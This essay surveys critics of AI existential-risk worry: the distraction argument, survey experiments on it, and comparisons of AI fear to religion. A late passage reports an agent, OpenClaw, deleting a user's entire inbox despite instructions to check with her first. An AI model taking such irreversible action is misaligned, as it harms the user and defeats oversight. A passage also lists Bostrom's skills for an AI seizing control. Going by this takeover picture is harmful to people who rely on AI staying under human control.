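Ng, Cegłowski and Crawford all thought superintelligence was a distraction, but their politics differed. Ng, who was chief scientist at Baidu and compared AI to electricity, thought scarce data was an obstacle to AI's spread, while Cegłowski thought companies were collecting far too much. Crawford's early examples are hard to place between these views, because the obvious way to fix a camera that fails on dark skin is to collect more photographs of dark-skinned people. Ng was helping to build the industry that Cegłowski and Crawford criticized, although Crawford was working for Microsoft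 when she criticized it.

### Whose attention?

The distraction claim comes in three versions, and evidence for or against one may have little bearing on the others. The first is that people who read about extinction will care less about biased software. Crawford and Calo worried more that money and research effort would go to the wrong problems. Ng complained that talk of a future catastrophe lets companies avoid blame or regulation for what they are doing now. Cegłowski's claim that executives were distracted doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because he was talking about the attention of a small number of powerful people.

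Critics still make the argument about political cover. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI's future as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as superintelligent instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She says they lobby to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws, which she calls "regulatory capture".

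MIRI wrote in 2017 that attention to one kind of danger would probably draw attention to related kinds rather than distract from them. It added that little would be lost by starting early on the long-term problems if they turned out to be easy. MIRI gave no evidence for the claim about attention, but two political scientists in Zurich tested it in 2024.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three survey experiments from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain. Each participant outside the control group read five headlines, with short opening texts, on one of three subjects: AI as a threat to humanity, harms AI causes now, or its benefits. The control group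 read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

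The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Distraction would appear as a negative number. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
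|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

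Six of the seven changes are positive, though only one is clearly larger than chance would explain. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. This fall is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it did not recur in the larger third study. That study had no British participants, however, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

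The experiments are good evidence about the effects of a few minutes of reading, but weaker evidence about years of news coverage, because a participant can rate every danger highly while a newspaper has limited space. Hoes's summary in a University of Zurich statement is more careful than the paper's title. She says only that talking about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

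Extinction warnings probably haven't drawn many supporters away from other causes, such as campaigns against biased software, partly because they seem to move few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group, found that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilization. People became more concerned about AI when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

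### Money and cover

Neither paper tests the claims about money and political cover. The "millions of dollars" Crawford complained of were small compared with worldwide AI revenues, which the research firm IDC put at $8 billion for 2016, according to Lynch. It is also unclear whether donors who feared superintelligence would otherwise have paid for studies of biased software.

Some funders of that work have since increased their support. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Interest in AI of every kind rose after ChatGPT, so larger grants don't prove there was no distraction, but they are evidence against the fear that funding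 for work on present harms would disappear.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. Their version starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Executives dominate debates on AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
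- Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

Another premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find most of the links in the distraction argument weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In February 2024, Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, so a present harm could still embarrass a company into acting. The distraction argument predicts the opposite of what happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws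 on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics because it did emphasize existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting can be expected to take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported but grant that some distraction may occur. For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against an AI takeover, so a developer with a limited budget would have to choose. Swoboda and colleagues rely on selected examples rather than a systematic count, and coauthor Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

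Swoboda and colleagues are least convincing when they answer the charge that talk of existential risk gives companies political cover. They argue that such talk did not cause executives to dominate policy debates, because executives already had power and money. But Ng and Gebru say that companies make use of such talk, and a company can use a fear it didn't create to protect power it already had. The paper's more relevant reply is that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, since they may demand more of it. Settling the matter would require comparing what companies say about extinction with what they lobby for, which neither Swoboda's group nor Hoes and Gilardi did.

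### From cameras to agents

Crawford's list of harms has grown a great deal since 2016. In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) describes a visit to a lithium mine in Nevada and argues that the AI industry depends on extracting minerals, the labor of workers around the world, and data from everyday life. Here she is closer to Cegłowski, who had complained that Silicon Valley did nothing for the poor people around it. She describes rows of homeless people's tents a short walk from San Francisco's start-ups. When Topol interviewed her after the release of ChatGPT, she said her concerns had "grown exponentially with the models."

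Crawford, by then a research professor at the University of Southern California, spoke at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026. Her main subject was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Ahmed (2026) reports in *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill* that she asked who would set the standards for agents and what limits they should have on the battlefield, and warned that agents upend privacy. She described a "shell game" in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each avoid responsibility for what an agent does. She expects regulators to demand a clear chain of accountability.

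Like Cegłowski and Brooks, Crawford distrusts the word "intelligence", but her reason is political. She objects that people have used it to divide populations and decide who is valuable. She also says that agents are "statistical probability at scale" and completely different from human minds. That difference doesn't stop them from becoming far more capable than people, just as a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah despite being completely different from one.

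According to Fortune (2026), one example Crawford gave in Barcelona was that Meta's head of AI safety had used an agent called OpenClaw and "it deleted her entire inbox." In a trial run, the safety head had used prompts telling the agent to check with her. For Crawford, the incident raises the question of who is responsible. It is also a small, present-day case of the problem MIRI was working on in 2017, which was how to build an AI that people can stop and correct.

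## What was distinctive about treating AI worry as a culture and a religion?

Crawford complained that the worriers were rich white men with little else to fear. Cegłowski was more interested in what the worry did to them. He asked, "What kind of person does sincerely believing this stuff turn you into?" and argued that even someone who found Bostrom's arguments persuasive should hesitate because of the culture around them. He was claiming that the belief is probably false, because it looks like a cult's, and also that it makes people behave badly, which could be so even if the belief is true.

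In Cegłowski's story about visitors in funny robes, the listener can't refute their case for the coming UFO. The visitors also have a brilliant argument for ignoring the feeling that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski answers that this argument is just more of the inside view. He knew he was easily persuaded, so being convinced by a case gave him little reason to think it was true.

### A God that people build

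Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "a clever hack" because it lets atheists imagine building a God instead of believing in one at the outset. In his account, the machine is omnipotent and omniscient, and it is either benevolent or the Devil, depending on how well the programmers did their job. He wrote that believers "need money" and say everyone has to act now because the fate of the world is at stake.

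On Idle Words he counts four ways in which superintelligence offers immortality:

1. A friendly AI invents medical nanotechnology that keeps the body young forever.
2. It scans brains, including the frozen heads of dead people, and runs them on a computer.
3. It reconstructs the dead from other people's memories, video and other records.
4. If our world is already a simulation, whoever runs it may have backups and might agree to reload them.

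The fourth depends on an argument that many people who believe in superintelligence find convincing. Suppose a historian in the far future simulates the Second World War to see what would have happened if Hitler had captured Moscow. The simulation is so detailed that the people in it are conscious, and they eventually build simulations of their own. One real world could then contain a vast number of simulated ones, so any given person is more likely to be in a simulation. Cegłowski called this "a powerful solvent for sanity". He argued that someone inside a simulation knows nothing about the rules of the world running it, and so might as well believe in magic.

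MIRI also found the simulation argument doubtful and said it had no bearing on whether AI safety was worth working on. It replied similarly to Cegłowski's claim that anyone worried about AI must adopt "an entire basket of deplorable beliefs", such as nanotechnology and the colonization of the galaxy. These beliefs often go together, but a person can fear AI and think nanotechnology won't work. MIRI is right about the logic, since Bostrom's argument depends on a very capable machine and doesn't depend on cryonics. The four routes do give people a motive to believe, however, so the number and brilliance of the believers are weaker evidence. This motive explains hope better than fear, since people who expect the machine to kill them get little comfort from that belief.

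### Teardrops and wagers

Cegłowski quoted a passage in which Bostrom represents all the happiness of one future life as a single teardrop of joy, and says the tears of everyone who might live could fill the Earth's oceans every second for "a hundred billion billion millennia". Cegłowski thought this was a heavy burden to put on a twenty-year-old developer. He also called the reasoning a "parlor trick", because a number that large stays large even when multiplied by a tiny probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a million billion lives is worth a million lives on average. This reasoning can therefore rank a project that will almost certainly fail above a malaria program that will almost certainly work.

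Cegłowski had met this reasoning before, under communism, where it was used to explain why everything was always broken and people lacked basic comforts. The world had to be fixed first, and then everyday life would improve. The comparison points to a real danger: the people who are supposed to benefit live too far in the future to complain when the promise fails. But the comparison fits those who promise a paradise built by AI better than those who warn of extinction and want developers to slow down.

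Etzioni made a similar point in 2020, in the MIT Technology Review article that listed his canaries. He compared preparing for an improbable superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. He called worry without warning signs "AI eschatology", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of the world. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, argues that the probability may be small but isn't tiny. According to the reply, it is much higher than the chance of having a car accident today, and people don't consider wearing a seat belt a form of Pascal's wager.

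The reply is right about the form of the argument. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the risk to the eight billion people already alive is reason enough for concern, without counting future lives. Etzioni's comparison works only if the chance is minuscule, and the argument's resemblance to theology doesn't show that it is. In his own survey, three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually.

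### Magic, prophets and shadows

In a September 2017 essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting AI, Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton forward in time and handing him an iPhone. Newton sees it glow, play church music and do arithmetic. Because he can't tell how it works, he can't tell its limits, and he might suppose that it never needs recharging or can turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people treat future AI the same way. When he doubts that it is dangerous, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He calls this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument", because nothing could refute it.

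Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and impossible to test with the technology of the time. Brooks was warning readers about a bad argument, but Cegłowski was worried about who had power. He said that people who feel sure of preposterous conclusions they reached through long chains of abstract reasoning "are the wrong people to be running a culture."

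MIRI agreed that the difficulty of testing was "a huge problem". It proposed stating ideas so precisely that a critic could find the mistake on a whiteboard, and added that some questions can only be addressed by argument. A child can safely test a theory about sandcastles, but testing a bad airplane design may kill the pilot, and existential risks are at the far end of that scale. The string-theory charge has weakened since 2016 because researchers can now run experiments on how AI models behave, as the persuasion studies did, but they still can't run them on a superintelligence.

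In a Globe and Mail essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker places the fear of AI in a much older tradition of doomsday prophecy that includes the Hebrew prophets, the Book of Revelation and the men with sandwich boards. He quotes the author Eric Zencey on the appeal of living in the Last Days, when one's life takes on historical meaning. His main modern example is the Y2K bug, which people feared would make computers fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, yet by Pinker's account many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems. He thinks annihilation by AI belongs in the same category.

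Pinker mostly uses the religious imagery to explain a mistake. In Popular Science he attributes the idea of an AI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence" to the fallacy that intelligence is a miraculous elixir. He thinks it is also a mistake to project "alpha-male psychology" onto AI, and adds that the "techno-prophets" rarely consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. Cegłowski similarly describes believers as projecting themselves onto AI, comparing them to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who shine flashlights on the side of the tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster. He goes further than Pinker in saying that they then start to imitate the monster.

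Pinker argues that doomsday thinking causes harm. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on a mythical "missile gap" and the 2003 invasion of Iraq on fear of weapons that Saddam Hussein might be developing. He also cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on themselves and those they loved. Pinker thinks doom makes ordinary people give up, while Cegłowski thinks it makes powerful people want to run the world. Both could be right, although the survey doesn't show whether gloom caused the selfishness.

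### AI cosplay

Cegłowski thought the most harmful social effect of AI anxiety was what he called "AI cosplay", in which people imitate a superintelligent machine. By Bostrom's account, a machine would need six skills to seize control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to amplify its own intelligence. Cegłowski thought believers in Silicon Valley were working through the same list. His favorite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator. Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and, according to Cegłowski, was doing secret political work to swing the 2016 election.

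Cegłowski had also seen rationalists, members of an online community devoted to clear reasoning, call people they thought ineffective "non-player characters", the video-game term for characters the software controls. He said the industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that nobody wanted to be Robin.

The list is poor evidence of imitation. Ambitious people pursued money, technology and influence long before anyone worried about AI. MIRI doubted that people interested in AI safety were any more manipulative than other programmers, and Cegłowski did not compare the two groups.

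Cegłowski had a stronger case when he said that people use the prospect of a superintelligence taking over as a reason to build one first. Altman had co-founded OpenAI ten months before the talk, though Cegłowski didn't mention it. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Altman's later statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and argues that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Researchers who thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety later left to found Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models. Belief in superintelligence therefore helped draw people into trying to build it.

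Cegłowski's remedy was "better scifi". He recommended the Polish writer Stanisław Lem and the Soviet brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and understood the limits of utopian thinking. MIRI replied with a passage from Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which a character predicts that an arms race will force both sides to build ever larger strategic computers, and that parliaments will give way to the machines because debating takes too long. MIRI added that Lem might not have shared the character's view. The passage is compatible with the humility about what people can do with technology that Cegłowski admired in Lem, but it would not calm anyone worried about AI.

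### Earlier and later versions

Cegłowski acknowledged that others had already made the comparison with religion by calling belief in the Singularity, the moment when machines surpass humans, the "nerd Apocalypse". Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, had found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robots and AI. The writers felt alienated from the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected humans to gain purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci's 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, discusses authors such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who hoped to copy their minds into machines and live forever. Cegłowski's main target was instead the fear of superintelligence.

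Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, came much closer to Cegłowski's argument. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked the "resplendent dogma" of people he called "cybernetic totalists". In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that technical people reject traditional religion and then re-create it, with an end of days and an all-powerful being. He applied this both to those who welcome the machines and to those who dread them, including Hawking and Musk. Edge, the website that published the essay, lists Brooks and Pinker among the participants in the discussion that followed.

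Lanier already focused mainly on the harm the belief does. Translation software depends on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who receive no payment for them. He argued that they go unpaid because people see the software as a creature that translates by itself. He compared the arrangement to building pyramids for a god when the real beneficiaries are the priests.

Cegłowski added an account of how the belief changes the people at the top. He said that the self-professed rationalists were the craziest people in his industry. In Lanier's essay, the damage comes through wages, careers and bad science. The priests he describes profit from their god but don't come to resemble it, and Lanier says he likes the people who have done well out of the digital economy and finds most of them "great".

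The best-known later version of this critique is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI and inherit the attitudes of eugenics. Torres told Religion News Service that the bundle promises immortality, an end to suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens", with frozen bodies as a form of resurrection. Cegłowski had listed most of these promises in 2016. Torres speaks as a former believer who left evangelical Christianity and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

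The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL framework "highly polemical" and says that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Brennan concedes a family resemblance, remarking that what Lutherans hate most is "a different kind of Lutheran", but objects to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of Brennan's friends think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

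Cegłowski used the comparison to religion against rich technologists, but Andreessen later used it against people who want to stop AI. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's gate, Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" for the violence of their followers. The 20-year-old suspect had called himself an "AI safetyist", but his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness, and AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. A single case like this is weak evidence of how the belief affects most people.

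Torres, unlike Cegłowski, thinks the race to AGI will end in human extinction if it succeeds. A person can therefore accept the whole comparison with religion and still believe the danger is real.

### Would a true warning look any different?

MIRI's main objection was that outside-view arguments are "too easy to level against correct atypical views". If the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose high-yield wheat helped to prevent famines, had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have rejected it, because almost nobody who makes such a claim is right. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. MIRI noted that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and results.

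An invented example shows how much a warning's resemblance to religion should count against it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 strange warnings are true, and that 90% of the false warnings and 60% of the true ones have religion-like features. Then 810 false warnings and 60 true ones look religious, so about 7% of the religious-looking warnings are true, compared with 10% of all the warnings. A listener should be a little more doubtful of a warning that looks religious, but has no reason to ignore it.

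To bring the chance down to 1%, the features would have to accompany only about 8% of true warnings. Some features on Cegłowski's list are probably more common than that. Any true warning of human extinction would involve enormous stakes and a need to act in time, and the people giving it would probably ask for money, so these features hardly distinguish true warnings from false ones. Robes and a choice of four kinds of immortality are better evidence that a warning is false, because a true warning doesn't need them.

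Cegłowski's own story about the alchemists also weakens his argument, because it shows that true claims can sound mystical. He imagined sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Newton, who would learn that people can make gold from other metals and that stars turn one element into another all the time. Cegłowski said these facts would sound like "pure mysticism" to the alchemists.

MIRI granted that it makes sense to be wary of someone who looks like a crank, but argued that appearances matter much less once one has heard the arguments. Cegłowski would presumably answer that he doesn't trust himself to judge the arguments. That is reasonable for someone who has been fooled before, but he still has to decide which appearances to go by. MIRI could point to respected scientists who took the risk seriously, such as Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Pinker compares the warnings to Y2K, while the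 LessWrong reply to Etzioni, written as COVID-19 was spreading, compares them to the warnings of people who had wanted to prepare for a pandemic before there was one.

None of this affects the claim about conduct. Pinker concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real", and the same is true of their characters. MIRI remarked that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by how impressive they found the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But temperament matters a lot in deciding who should control a bomb. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Bostrom thinks, grandiose people who see others as non-player characters are a bigger problem than if the danger were a fantasy.

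### What Dylan Matthews took back

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He expected talk of mosquito nets and farm animals, but found a headline panel on AI with Bostrom, Russell and Musk. He wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist was drawing the movement away from the world's poorest people.

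In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews wrote in 2026 that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He retracted his dismissal of the idea that AI could be hugely important, improve quickly and reshape society. He also gave up two of the rules of thumb behind that dismissal, both outside-view arguments: that mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if the matter were serious, and that anything that smacked of futurism should be distrusted.

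He writes that his error was not "failing to adopt the exact assessment" of the dangers that the community's members held, and points out that they disagreed among themselves. He is still extremely skeptical of forecasts that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and he doesn't expect AI-run robot factories in the desert anytime soon. His reversal therefore counts against treating powerful AI as a fantasy, but it is not evidence that such an AI would turn on people. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism.

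Matthews now trusts this community more because of its record. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion. This is also an outside-view argument, but it favors the believers. It has the usual weakness, since a good forecast of spending is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Matthews himself notes that such speculation can go badly wrong, as it did among the extropians, who argued about AI and mind uploading in the 1990s.

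In 2015, Matthews met Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its model, Claude. Matthews presents their careers as a gamble that succeeded. Their careers also fit Cegłowski's complaint, because they took the danger seriously and are now helping to build the technology. Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic and knows others who consider the company part of the problem, regularly goes to parties where half the guests think the other half "is driving humanity extinct."
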